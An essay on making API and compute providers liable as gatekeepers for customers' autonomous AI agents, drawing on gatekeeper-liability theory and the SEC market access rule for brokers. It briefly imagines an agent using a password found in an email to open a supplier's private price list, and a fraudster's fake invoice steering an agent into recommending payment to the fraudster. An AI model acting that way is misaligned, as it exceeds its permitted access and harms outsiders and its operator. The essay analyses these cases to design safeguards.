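# Making API and Compute Providers Responsible Gatekeepers for Autonomous AI Agents

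## Gatekeepers and the suppliers behind an autonomous agent

In liability law, a gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent misconduct by withholding a service or cooperation that the wrongdoer needs. A bartender, for example, can refuse to serve another drink to a drunk customer who has a car outside. *Reluctant Guardians* (Boatright, 2007) lists bartenders as gatekeepers alongside accountants, lawyers, bankers, rating agencies, physicians, internet service providers and gun dealers.

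Gatekeeper liability is legal responsibility for failing to prevent someone else's misconduct when in a position to do so. The standard account, *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), distinguishes gatekeepers from primary wrongdoers, who commit the misconduct or profit from it. Kraakman holds that in most settings this liability supplements the punishment of wrongdoers rather than replacing it. The central cases come from corporate finance. For example, a lawyer or accountant can block a fraudulent sale of securities by declining to provide the legal opinion or audit that the deal requires (Darrow, 2014, *Pharmaceutical Gatekeepers*).

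The primary wrongdoer in the bar example is the customer who drives. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) notes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. Some do, however, and the bar earns money on every drink, including the one it should not have served. A company that sells access to an AI model likewise earns its fee on every request, harmful or harmless, though an ordinary fee is very different from a share in the proceeds of a fraud.

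Legal writers disagree on whether reporting misconduct counts as gatekeeping. A bartender who calls the police after a drunk customer has driven away, for example, has reported the misconduct without preventing it. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, reads Kraakman as contrasting whistleblowers with gatekeepers. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, treats the whistleblower as one of three gatekeeper roles, along with the bouncer, who turns people away on simple grounds, and the chaperone, who knows a client well and supervises the client's conduct over time. The narrower usage, which excludes reporting, is clearer for AI suppliers, because a supplier could report a suspicious customer and keep serving it, or cut the customer off and tell nobody.

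"Gatekeeper" has a separate meaning in European competition law. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses the word for large digital platforms that form an important gateway between businesses and their users, and it bans unfair practices by them. Both meanings now apply to some of the same companies. In June, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) set out a provisional view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud services in the EU, should fall under the Act. The Commission brought both under it on 8 December 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*, and Amazon's cloud business said it would appeal. The DMA is concerned with powerful platforms treating businesses unfairly, and designation under it does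 not make either company answerable for what its customers do with a rented machine. Gatekeeper liability addresses suppliers that serve customers they should have refused.

### Liability with and without fault

A gatekeeper's duty can be based on strict liability, which makes it responsible for harm no matter how much care it took, or on negligence, which makes it responsible only for harm that results from a lack of reasonable care.

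A person can be negligent by making it possible for someone else to do wrong. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) quote a section of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, under which conduct can be careless because it foreseeably "permits the improper conduct" of another person. They give the example of Owen, who hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing that Duncan is heavily intoxicated. Duncan then runs someone down. Owen is careless because he knows Duncan is drunk. If Duncan had seemed sober and Owen had no reason to suspect otherwise, a negligence claim against Owen would probably fail, but a strict liability rule would still hold him liable.

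Zittrain recounts two early internet cases that applied this difference to online services. In 1991 a court considered an allegedly defamatory newsletter in a data library run by the online service CompuServe. The court treated CompuServe like a bookseller, which is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation, and CompuServe won. In 1995 another court considered a message on a bulletin board run by Prodigy, a competing service that screened its boards for objectionable material. Because Prodigy screened, the court treated it like a newspaper publisher, which is as liable as the original speaker. The service that did more to police its users therefore faced the heavier liability, and the court acknowledged that Prodigy might choose to become more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision by statute in 1996. Anyone drafting a duty for AI suppliers still faces the same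 problem, because a rule that makes suppliers more liable if they check gives them a reason not to check.

### An agent and the services it runs on

An autonomous agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through many actions with little human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine in 2025, choosing stock, finding suppliers and setting prices. The agent found suppliers for specialty drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. A later version ran at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

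Most agents depend on services from several companies. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. An API provider runs an AI model on its own or rented machines, and customers send text to the model over the internet. They receive its replies and pay according to use, but never hold a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with a suitable machine can download them and run the model without the developer's API.

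Rented compute is time on machines in a compute provider's data centre. The customer pays by the hour or month to run programs there. An API or compute provider may run a know-your-customer (KYC) check to verify who the customer is, and sometimes what the service is for. Banks do this when someone opens an account.

Suppose a small bicycle repair firm sets up an agent to spend less time buying parts. The agent's program runs on a rented server and calls a model through an API. The agent has an email account for writing to parts suppliers and a payment credential, such as a virtual card number, for paying them. The firm is the operator, meaning the customer who builds or runs an agent on a provider's service. The mechanic who types in a request is the user.

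Suppose the mechanic asks for forty sets of brake pads by Friday at the best price. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, breaks down the working cycle of such an agent, and the order would go roughly as follows:

1. The program on the server sends the API provider a block of text with the mechanic's request, the firm's standing instructions and a list of the tools available, here email and payment.
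2. The model returns text that recommends an action, for example an email to three suppliers asking for quotes. The model itself sends no email.
3. The program accepts the recommendation and passes it to the email service, which can carry out the request or refuse it.
4. The quotes arrive. The program adds them to the earlier text and sends everything back to the API provider, because the model keeps no memory between requests.
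5. The model recommends paying the cheapest supplier, and the program submits the payment.

The cycle repeats until the program has nothing left to do. A program under the operator's control must act on each recommendation before it has any effect, and the operator can make that program wait for a person's approval. Many operators will not want to, since the agent is meant to save someone's time.

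### Who can see and stop what

The parties behind the purchasing agent see very different parts of what it does. The table shows what each can usually see, though the details vary with contracts and technical settings.

| Party | Part in the example | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model | None of the firm's requests, unless it also runs the API | Some kinds of reply, by training the model to refuse; it cannot recall downloaded copies |
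| API provider | Runs the model and returns its replies | Text of requests and replies, account identity, timing and volume of use | A single reply, or the whole account |
| Compute provider | Rents out the server | Account identity, bills, machine usage, amount and destination of network traffic; ordinarily not the text | The server or its network connection |
| Email service | Carries messages to and from parts suppliers | Messages, addresses and account identity | A message, or the mailbox |
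| Payment service | Moves the money | Payer, payee, amount and time of attempted and completed payments | A payment before it completes, or the credential |
| Operator | The repair firm | Everything the program records | Any action, or the whole agent |
| User | The mechanic | The request and whatever the agent reports back | The request, and later steps if the operator allows it |

One company may fill several of these roles. The developer of a model often runs the API for it, and a large cloud company may rent out servers and also offer other developers' models through its own API. The EU's AI Act divides the parties differently, allocating duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between these three roles. The repair firm would probably be both a system provider and a deployer, but the company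 that rents it a server does not clearly fit any of the three.

A fake invoice shows how information is split among the suppliers. Suppose a fraudster, posing as a parts supplier the firm already uses, emails the agent an invoice with new bank details. The email service carries the message. The program forwards the text to the API provider, which returns a recommendation to pay. The payment service sees the amount and an unfamiliar account, but not the correspondence behind them. The compute provider sees a little network traffic, much like the previous hour's. The API provider has the most to read, but it lacks the firm's records of its real suppliers, and the text alone may not show that the invoice is fake. Only the operator can easily compare the new bank details with the old ones.

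Zittrain noticed the same problem with bulletin boards, whose operators would have had to judge whether messages were true about people and businesses they knew nothing about. Lawyers and accountants can act as chaperones because they learn their clients' business by working for them. An API provider with a very large number of customers reads much more text than any accountant but knows much less about each client. A compute provider is better placed to act as a bouncer, turning away an account because of who holds it or how the machine behaves.

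If the repair firm is itself a fraud and uses the agent to order parts on stolen cards, the operator sees everything but does not want to stop it. Only the outside suppliers are then both able and possibly willing to intervene, and Kraakman's idea suits this situation best. It applies less well to the mistaken payment to a fraudster, because there the agent's operator is a victim. An honest operator's agent can also harm outsiders, for instance by using a password it found in an email to open a supplier's private price list. Nobody at the firm intended that, so a duty on the outside suppliers would have to address it by some means other than refusing to deal with bad customers.

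An API provider can also stop an agent more precisely than a compute provider can. It can withhold a single reply without affecting the rest of the firm's work. A compute provider that shuts down the server stops the agent along with anything else the firm runs there, and may leave an order paid for but without a delivery address. Neither can reverse a completed payment. An operator who expects a refusal can program the agent to send its requests to a second API provider, or rent a more powerful server and run an open-weight model there. If the operator runs its own model, no API provider sees the text, and the compute provider is still involved but has only a limited view.

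### Responsibility for customers' agents

Should the API provider or the compute provider be responsible for what a customer's agent does, and could a regulator make such a duty work?

Burgess gives a reason to answer no to the first question. He relies on Promise Theory, a framework for describing systems made up of independent parts, and on what he calls the Downstream Principle, which says that whoever receives an offer decides whether to use it and is therefore responsible for using it. In his view, the model's reply is only an offer to the agent. However inappropriate the reply, the agent's program determines whether the agent acts on it, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible. Burgess expects attempts to blame the upstream provider to end in frustration and conflict.

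This is a good account of who acted, but gatekeeper liability depends on who could have prevented the act, and Burgess's analysis is compatible with such liability. He points out that the model provider does not have to respond to a request, and he accepts that a negligent policy on what to offer could shift some of the blame to the provider. Similarly, the customer chose to drink and then drive, but the bartender could have refused to serve them. Whether a gatekeeper who can refuse should have a legal duty to do so depends partly on how reliably the gatekeeper can prevent the harm and how burdensome doing so would be.

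The second question is partly about bargaining power. Van Loo compares two ways of using one company to police another. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor, the auditor's main sanction was refusing to sign off on Facebook's reports, and Facebook could respond by hiring a different auditor. When regulators require Facebook to police the developers of apps on its platform, the threat is much stronger, because losing access to Facebook can ruin a developer. API and compute providers are between the two. Their customers pay them, as Facebook paid its auditor, and can leave, but a customer whose agent works well with only one company's model is less free to do so. Laidlaw adds that the people subject to a gatekeeper's decisions have rights of their own, which the traditional theory tends to neglect. A wrongly suspended account could leave the repair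 firm without parts for a week.

The US market access rule already imposes such a duty on securities brokers, who must control the risks of orders that clients send to market through them. It is the closest model for a rule on agents because in both cases a customer's software acts quickly through a supplier's service.

Both questions concern agents that customers build and run. A provider that runs its own agent is that agent's operator, and any claim against it concerns its own conduct. Anthropic was in that position with the vending machine in its offices, because it had both developed the model and deployed the agent.

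## The economic theory of gatekeeper liability

In 1986 Kraakman set four conditions for imposing gatekeeper liability, which Zittrain quotes:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
- Potential gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whichever other suppliers they could use.
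- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took into account the burden on innocent third parties, because a supplier that has to guard against a few bad customers becomes harder for everyone else to deal with.

### Why penalties on wrongdoers fall short

Huang's University of Chicago dissertation sets out the standard account of deterrence, which comes from the economist Gary Becker. A person who weighs gains against losses will break the law if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine should therefore deter as much as a guaranteed fine of $100,000, and the state needs fewer investigators for the larger fine. The argument fails if the offender has only $20,000, because the expected penalty is then $2,000 however large the fine is. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Prison works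 on people without money but is expensive, and if minor offences already carry the maximum sentence, an offender risks nothing more by committing a worse one. The state therefore has to catch more offenders, which is also expensive. A business that already deals with them may notice them earlier and at lower cost.

Gatekeepers add less where the police are good at catching wrongdoers. Huang's example of this concerns potential victims, but it applies equally well to gatekeepers who report what they find. If the police catch half of 100 wrongdoers and private checks independently catch half, together they catch 75, so the private checks add 25. If the police catch 60 instead, the total rises to 80 and the private checks add only 20.

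Kraakman would impose liability only where gatekeepers have too little private incentive to act without it. Huang's summary of Kraakman instead treats an existing incentive as a qualification for being a gatekeeper, because the state then spends less on disciplining the gatekeeper. The two readings are compatible if gatekeepers have some incentive to act, but not enough. For example, an auditor who misses a fraud loses some reputation, and investors may then charge its other clients more for capital, but the fees from one large client can outweigh that loss.

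The reliability condition mostly concerns substitution, in which a wrongdoer refused by one gatekeeper moves to another supplier or to its own equipment. In an extreme case that Zittrain describes, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 against Grokster, a company that distributed software for sharing files directly between users' computers. The ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software, because the newest file-sharing networks often had no central service that anyone could shut down. Refusal alone also does a wrongdoer little harm, because, as Huang points out, someone whom a gatekeeper turns away usually faces no punishment for trying and is free to try the next supplier.

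### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman's bouncers and chaperones prevent misconduct in different ways. A bouncer can turn a customer away because of a single fact, such as a name on a sanctions list, and needs to know very little about what the customer plans to do. A chaperone can also influence a client's conduct. An auditor, for example, can ask a company to correct a doubtful entry in its accounts, and refuse to sign only if the company will not do so.

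Bouncers are useful only if wrongdoers look different from other customers when they arrive. A fraudster who registers a real company and pays with a valid card looks like any other customer. A chaperone might notice later, when the company starts ordering goods on other people's cards, but it has to pay for supervision as long as the relationship lasts. It also has a reason to be lenient, because the business relationship that lets it watch a client closely gives it an interest in keeping that client. This is how the law professor John Coffee, as Huang recounts, explained the failure of gatekeepers at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

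A gatekeeper can also act only after receiving a complaint. Zittrain discusses a rule under which an online service would remove a defamatory message after the injured person reported it, and would cut off subscribers who kept posting such messages. The service would then act more like a bouncer than a chaperone, because others would tell it whom to exclude. For an AI supplier, this could mean suspending an agent after a business complained that the agent was breaking into its price lists. Such a rule costs little, but it can only prevent further misconduct after the first complaint.

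### Strict liability and honest clients

Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, showed that strict liability can go wrong when clients differ in their intentions. A strictly liable gatekeeper pays for all the harm it fails to prevent, which seems to give it the right incentive, but it also raises its price to cover the expected liability. If it cannot tell good clients from bad ones, it has to charge all of them for the risk, and the higher price may drive out only the law-abiding clients.

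Suppose an API provider has 10,000 clients, one of whom will use its model to cause $5 million of harm, and the provider does not know which one. Under strict liability it expects to pay $5 million, or $500 per client, and adds that to each client's price. A bicycle repair firm that gains only $300 a year from its AI purchasing agent cancels, but a fraudster who hopes to steal several hundred thousand dollars pays the extra $500. If half the honest clients leave, the provider must spread the same $5 million over about 5,000 clients, so the surcharge doubles to about $1,000 and more honest clients leave.

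Langenbucher (2026) writes in *AI Gatekeepers* that, according to Hamdani, strict liability may drive out law-abiding clients and leave the number of wrongdoers unchanged, make the whole market unravel, or have no effect on the market. An API provider would presumably keep its customers if they all valued the API far above the surcharge.

The effect is weaker when gatekeepers monitor their clients, which Hamdani acknowledges liability also induces them to do. A provider that learns to recognise risky clients can refuse them or charge them more. The objection also matters less for accidents than for fraud. If every operator's agent is about equally likely to make an expensive mistake, a surcharge makes the price of running an agent reflect the damage agents do to other people, and an operator unwilling to pay that price should arguably not run one.

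### Negligence and required checks

Under a negligence rule, a provider that took reasonable care pays nothing if the fraudster gets through. It passes on only the cost of its checks, perhaps $20 per client, instead of the $500, so honest clients have much less reason to leave.

Negligence is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide what care is reasonable. According to Langenbucher, Hamdani considers it the best rule when regulators are perfectly informed, which they seldom are. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide what care is reasonable. Huang cites the law professor Frank Partnoy, who favours strict liability partly because he thinks gatekeepers spend too much on satisfying the legal definition of due diligence.

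A case that Langenbucher recounts shows how unpredictable the negligence standard can be. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had assessed the manufacturer under EU rules on medical devices, and injured patients sued TÜV for failing to uncover the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules imposed no general duty to make unannounced inspections or read the manufacturer's business records. It left liability to national law. German courts then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. New EU rules later required unannounced visits.

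Such rules allow what Huang calls act-based liability, in which a gatekeeper is liable for skipping a required step. Huang's introductory examples include HSBC, which paid an $85 million fine for inadequate monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing and for poor risk assessment. The regulator has to choose the required steps in advance and may choose badly. But the gatekeeper knows what it has to do, and nobody has to show that a particular lapse led to a particular crime.

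Negligence liability also makes gatekeepers less willing to learn about wrongdoing. Cunningham (2007), in *Beyond Liability*, notes that auditors have long resisted committing to look for fraud, because gatekeepers fear that showing they can do something will make them liable for not doing it. Prodigy's loss in court is an example of what they fear. A law could remove this fear by protecting suppliers that check in good faith but miss something. Cunningham proposes rewarding effective gatekeepers as well as penalizing ineffective ones.

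### Wrongdoers who cannot pay

Judgment-proof wrongdoers are a problem for victims as well as for deterrence. If an operator with $50,000 in assets causes $5 million of harm, its victims can recover at most 1% of their loss from it. They can't recover the rest from a careful provider under a negligence rule, but under strict liability the provider compensates them in full if it can pay. A small company that resells rented servers might also go bankrupt, and strict liability would then deter it no better than it deterred the operator.

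Several proposals try to compensate victims without exposing gatekeepers to unlimited claims. Langenbucher reports that most advocates of strict liability for financial gatekeepers would modify it, for instance by capping damages. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, sketches a federal workers' compensation-style scheme for some kinds of AI. It would pay victims scheduled amounts through an administrative process and replace their claims under state tort law. For financial and legal AI, Logue would instead apply existing tort and fiduciary principles. The federal scheme would separate compensation from prevention, so a regulator could still require specific checks without making compensation depend on them.

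### A test for requiring a check

Whatever form the duty takes, a check is worth requiring only if it prevents more harm than it costs. A simple version of the test is:

**p × d × (1 − s) × H > c + f × b**

The left side is the expected harm prevented per client, and the right side is the cost per client.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Misuse rate: share of clients who would cause serious harm | 1 in 10,000 |
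| d | Detection rate: share of those clients whom the check catches | 0.6 |
| s | Share of caught clients who substitute and cause the same harm anyway | 0.5 or 0.95 |
| H | Harm that each such client causes | $5 million |
| c | Cost of the check per client | $20 |
| f | False positive rate: share of harmless clients whom the check wrongly refuses | 1% |
| b | Loss per wrongly refused client | $1,000 |

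The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Without substitution, the check would prevent 0.0001 × 0.6 × $5 million, or $300 of harm per client. If half of the caught clients go elsewhere, the gain is $150. The cost is $20 plus 1% of $1,000, or $30, so the check is worth its cost. If 95% go elsewhere, the gain falls to $15 and the check is no longer worth it. The gain equals the cost when 90% go elsewhere (s = 0.9).

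Among 10,000 clients, this check would refuse about 100 harmless ones and catch the single wrongdoer 60% of the time, or roughly 170 wrong refusals for each wrongdoer caught. The check can still pass because the harm from a wrongdoer is so large compared with a refused client's loss. If each wrong refusal cost $15,000, perhaps because a business lost its main customer while its agent was offline, the cost side would rise to $170 and the check would fail even at s = 0.5. Huang would also count losses to people other than the refused client. When banks withdraw service from customers who look risky, the resulting poverty also harms the rest of society.

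A regulator should apply the test to each tightening of a check as well as to the check as a whole. Suppose s is 0.7 and a stricter version catches 80% of wrongdoers but wrongly refuses 5% of harmless clients. As a whole, the stricter version passes, because it prevents $120 of harm at a cost of $70. But the original version prevents $90 of harm at a cost of $30, so the tightening fails. It prevents another $30 of harm but costs another $40, which reduces the net benefit from $60 to $50.

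The value of s depends on how many suppliers have to run the check. If one API provider acts alone, almost every fraudster it refuses can go to a competitor, and s may be 0.95. If all the large providers must run the same check, s might fall to 0.5. A legal duty on all of them can therefore be worthwhile even if the same check would be pointless for one company acting alone. Estimating how many wrongdoers actually switch requires empirical evidence.

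A provider's costs and benefits also differ from society's. Under strict liability, the provider saves the full $300 per client by running the check, whatever the value of s, because it owes nothing for harm that a refused client causes through someone else's service. At s = 0.95 it would still run the check, even though doing so causes more harm than good. It would also give too little weight to wrong refusals. If it earns $100 a year from a client who would lose $1,000 if refused, it counts only a tenth of the client's loss.

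Huang describes a resulting competition in which each bank tries to be a little stricter than its rivals, so that money launderers will use the rivals instead. The rivals respond by becoming stricter too, and all of them end up with excessive checks. Huang compares this to residents on both sides of a river raising their levees to send floods to the other side. Where such displacement is the main concern, Huang prefers negligence or act-based liability to strict liability.

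### Strict liability for firms that certify AI

Langenbucher considers strict liability for a different group of AI gatekeepers, namely firms that audit or certify whether AI systems comply with the law. They include established auditors and law firms, new specialist companies, and the EU's notified bodies, which have public accreditation to assess products. She argues against transplanting strict liability to them from proposals about financial markets, for these reasons:

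- **Unsettled concepts.** Researchers disagree on what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, whereas financial auditors work with settled terms such as "going concern".
- **Changing law.** AI laws are new and often vague, and they leave much to agencies and standard-setters. Lawsuits under them are hard to predict, which makes insurance expensive.
- **No equivalent of the independent auditor.** Some certifiers are consultants whom nobody expects to be independent. Others are independent but examine a single product on narrow questions.
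- **Little reputation at stake.** A new company without a reputation may find it profitable to issue overly favourable certificates.
- **Public expectations.** Consumers will read a certificate as approval of the whole product, although the certifier may have examined only bias or robustness and had limited access to the data and model.

In a June 2026 summary, Langenbucher adds that certifiers could face lawsuits they cannot reasonably defend and would respond with excessive monitoring. She proposes public disclosure of testing methods, accreditation and independence requirements, and bodies similar to audit committees within client companies. Neither the United States nor Germany adopted strict liability of auditors towards investors, even after major accounting frauds in both countries, which also supports her case.

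Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, worry about the opposite problem, too little liability. They study outside advisers on corporate compliance in the United States and find that these advisers almost never face lawsuits, even after enormous failures. Plaintiffs generally have to show bad faith, and the documents that could prove it belong to corporate managers, who have little wish to sue. Managers also pay the advisers partly for plausible deniability. Eckstein and Shapira want advisers to face more liability, with damages capped and reduced for other parties' fault. Both positions are compatible with a fault-based duty that victims can enforce.

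Langenbucher's reasons apply unevenly to API and compute providers, which supply an input and do not vouch for anyone. The argument about public expectations mostly does not apply, because a parts supplier that receives an email from a repair firm's agent does not treat the firm's choice of model, let alone server, as evidence that the firm is honest. Providers would issue no certificates, so the lack of an independent auditor matters less, and they could not profit by selling favourable ones. They could still attract customers by asking few questions, however, and a reputation for doing so would appeal most to the customers a duty is meant to exclude.

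Whether her point about unsettled concepts applies depends on how a legislator words the duty. A duty to "verify the identity of the account holder" is fairly clear, but a duty to "prevent harmful use" is not, because the same request to test a website for weaknesses may come from its owner or from an attacker. The cost of insurance is at least as serious a problem for a large API provider as for a certifier, since one model may serve a very large number of agents and a single flaw could produce many claims at once.

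The argument that carries over best is Langenbucher's point that a certifier with limited access is not the cheapest cost avoider, meaning the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. API and compute providers also have limited access, as the fake invoice showed, and compute providers see even less. Both may also monitor too much, because a provider bears only part of the loss when it refuses an honest customer. Strict liability is therefore a poor general rule for these providers too, though Hamdani's surcharge and the limits on what they can see are better reasons than any confusion about certificates.

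### Kraakman's conditions for API and compute providers

Penalties already work reasonably well on many operators. A large retailer whose agent breaks into a competitor's systems has a known address, assets and a reputation to lose. The case for a gatekeeper is strongest for operators who hide their identity, live beyond the reach of the courts or have no money. It is weaker for an honest repair firm, because ordinary negligence law can address its accidents up to the limit of its assets and insurance. Whether penalties work depends on the operator, so this part of the case is the same for API providers and compute providers. It suggests that checks should concentrate on a minority of accounts.

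API providers probably have stronger private incentives than compute providers to prevent misuse. Journalists reporting on a fraud may name the model the fraudster used, but are unlikely to name the company that rented out the server. Both providers have a financial reason to reject stolen payment cards, because they may lose the fee. Neither automatically loses anything when a paying customer's agent defrauds a stranger. Existing incentives therefore favour checks that protect the provider, so a legal duty would have to add checks that protect other people.

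Reliable prevention is the hardest condition to meet. An API provider's refusal is effective if the agent needs a model that only a few companies offer and all of them run similar checks. If an open-weight model on a rented machine can do the job, the refusal mainly inconveniences the customer. A compute provider's refusal achieves very little against the program behind the purchasing agent, which is small and would run on almost any server, or on a laptop in the shop. A large open-weight model needs more powerful hardware, which fewer companies rent out. Checks by compute providers are therefore more promising for customers who have switched from an API to such a model than for those who still use an API.

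API and compute providers differ most in their costs. An API provider already processes every request and can have software examine the text, so it can act as a chaperone without hiring someone to follow each client. It can also withhold one reply instead of closing the account, which makes b much smaller. But it runs the check far more often. At a false positive rate of only 0.1%, an agent that makes 1,000 requests a day would lose one harmless request every day. A compute provider can act as a bouncer fairly cheaply by checking identity and payment when a customer opens an account. To supervise what an agent writes, it would need access to customers' machines, which it ordinarily does not have. Everyone who rents a server would then lose confidentiality, which is one of the costs to innocent parties that Kraakman wanted to count.

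Making both suppliers liable creates another difficulty. Tuch (2010), in *Multiple Gatekeepers*, criticised earlier writers for assuming that one gatekeeper acts alone, when several lawyers, bankers and accountants usually work on the same transaction. Huang explains that if they share liability, each has a reason to save effort and rely on the others. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) also warns of gaps and overlaps between them. An API provider might assume that the compute provider had verified the operator's identity, while the compute provider assumed that the API provider would notice a fraud in the text. Separate duties would reduce this risk by making each provider answer for the checks it can perform. The compute provider could not then excuse a missing identity check by pointing to the API provider's monitoring.

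## How market access rules make brokers control client orders

Only members of a US stock exchange can trade on it directly. Everyone else sends orders through a member broker, and each order carries the broker's market participant identifier (MPID), a code that identifies the broker. In sponsored access, a client sends orders to an exchange under its broker's MPID, often bypassing the broker's own systems. The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), makes the broker responsible for checking these orders before they reach the exchange.

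### Unfiltered access before 2010

Before the rule, some brokers did not check sponsored clients' orders until the orders had reached the exchange. Clients wanted this unfiltered or "naked" access because it was fast. A firm whose algorithms compete to reach a price first loses trades if a broker's systems delay its orders by even a fraction of a millisecond. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that naked access accounted for 38% of trading volume in US shares.

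In January 2010, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) proposed ending the practice, and the SEC adopted the final rule that November. In the final rule's release, the SEC objected that some brokers simply relied on clients' assurances that the clients had their own controls. Such a broker might not know what was happening under its MPID and had no way to stop it. The broker still had to pay for the trades if the client could not, and if the broker also failed, the loss could spread to other firms.

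To show how quickly a loss could grow, the SEC described a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for an average of 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. In a real case on 30 September 2008, mistaken orders from a single market participant briefly pushed Google's share price down by 93%, and the Nasdaq exchange had to cancel many trades. A person watching a screen is too slow to prevent such errors, but an automatic check can block the orders as fast as the algorithm sends them.

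Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, compared unfiltered access to giving your car keys to a friend who has no licence and letting the friend drive alone. Unlike Owen, who knew that Duncan was drunk, a broker that offered this access had arranged not to find out whether its client's orders were dangerous.

Any broker could have introduced checks on its own, but its fastest clients would probably have moved to a broker without them. A rule for every broker makes such a move harder. The SEC wanted controls "on a market-wide basis", according to its staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which do not bind the Commission. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokers' self-regulatory body under SEC supervision, explains on its page *Market Access* that the rule effectively prohibits naked access, because brokers must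 apply their controls before a trade.

### Which brokers and orders the rule covers

The rule applies to brokers with market access, meaning those that belong to an exchange or subscribe to an alternative trading system (ATS), a trading venue that is not registered as an exchange. An ATS operator must also comply if it gives access to non-broker subscribers. The rule covers shares, share options, exchange-traded funds, debt securities and some derivatives, but not ordinary futures contracts.

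The market access rule applies whether a person types an order or a program generates it. It also covers orders that a broker places for itself, such as those that ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. It does not cover firms that only settle trades or brokers that reach the exchange only through another broker. The duty for each order therefore falls on the broker whose access the order uses, which avoids much of the difficulty with multiple gatekeepers.

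### Checks on money and mistakes

A broker must set a credit threshold for each client and a capital threshold for its own trading, and block any order that would take the total over the relevant threshold. The rule gives no dollar amounts. SEC staff expect the broker to use reasonable business judgement, based on the client's business, finances and trading patterns, and to document its decision. The broker should be able to show how the threshold meaningfully limits its exposure, and it must keep checking that the threshold still suits the client. A $5 billion threshold for a client with $10 million in assets would be hard to justify.

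The broker must also block orders that look like mistakes by setting limits on price and size, for single orders or for orders over a short period, and by checking for duplicates. Sensible limits depend on the security. An order for 50,000 shares may be routine for a large company's stock but absurd for one that trades 10,000 shares a day. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) criticises brokers that exempt whole types of orders from these checks, such as orders to trade at the closing price.

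Both kinds of check have to stop a bad order before it enters the market. Brokers had asked whether they could instead garble the order so that the exchange could not process it, or send it followed immediately by a cancellation, known as "chase and cancel". SEC staff rejected both because garbled orders may cause problems for the exchange and a cancellation may arrive too late.

### Checks on legal requirements

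Four further provisions concern compliance with the law and with exchange rules:

- **Requirements before entry.** The broker must block an order unless it meets every rule that applies before an order enters the market. For example, a short seller sells borrowed shares, and the broker generally needs reasonable grounds to believe that the shares can be borrowed. Trading halts also come under this provision.
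- **Restricted securities.** The broker must block orders for securities that it or the client may not trade. A bank advising on a secret merger, for instance, may have to stop trading in the companies involved.
- **Authorised users.** Only people whom the broker has approved may use its trading technology and systems.
- **Surveillance.** The broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately after execution.

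The surveillance provision covers misconduct that a check on a single order cannot detect. A trader can manipulate a price by placing large orders and cancelling them before they trade, and each order may look normal on its own, so the broker must also look for suspicious patterns afterwards.

These provisions create no new offences for clients. The SEC said it meant neither to expand nor to reduce the underlying requirements. A client that breaks a short-selling rule breaks the same rule as before, but its broker now also has a duty to catch the order.

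### Who controls the checks

The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A client cannot raise its own credit limit, for example, and neither can a sister company of the broker. The broker must be able to monitor the checks directly and adjust them in real time.

A broker may use software from an exchange or another supplier if the supplier is independent of the client and the broker alone controls the settings. The broker must also investigate whether the software works, because SEC staff do not accept reliance on the supplier's word, even when the supplier is an exchange. FINRA found that some firms did not understand how their vendors' controls worked, and that others wrongly let a trading venue set the financial limits for their orders. A broker can place the controls on the client's premises but must monitor them closely, since the client could tamper with them.

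There is a narrow exception for clients that are themselves brokers. Suppose a small broker with no exchange membership sends its customers' orders through a larger one. The small broker knows its customers and may be better able to check, for instance, whether a seller already owns the shares. The larger broker may hand over that check if:

- the small broker is trading for customers and not for itself;
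- the larger broker has investigated it thoroughly and reasonably concluded that it can do the check more effectively;
- a written contract specifies which controls the small broker takes on.

The larger broker must then review the small broker's performance regularly and end the arrangement if necessary. It remains ultimately responsible for whether the controls work. The exception covers only regulatory checks, so the larger broker cannot hand over the credit threshold or the checks for mistaken orders. But it can set one credit threshold for the small broker instead of a separate one for each of that broker's customers.

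At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls are effective, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The certification makes it harder for senior managers to treat the checks as purely technical, but it does not ensure that the review is thorough. FINRA found firms whose records did not list the systems and limits they had reviewed.

### A day of orders from one client

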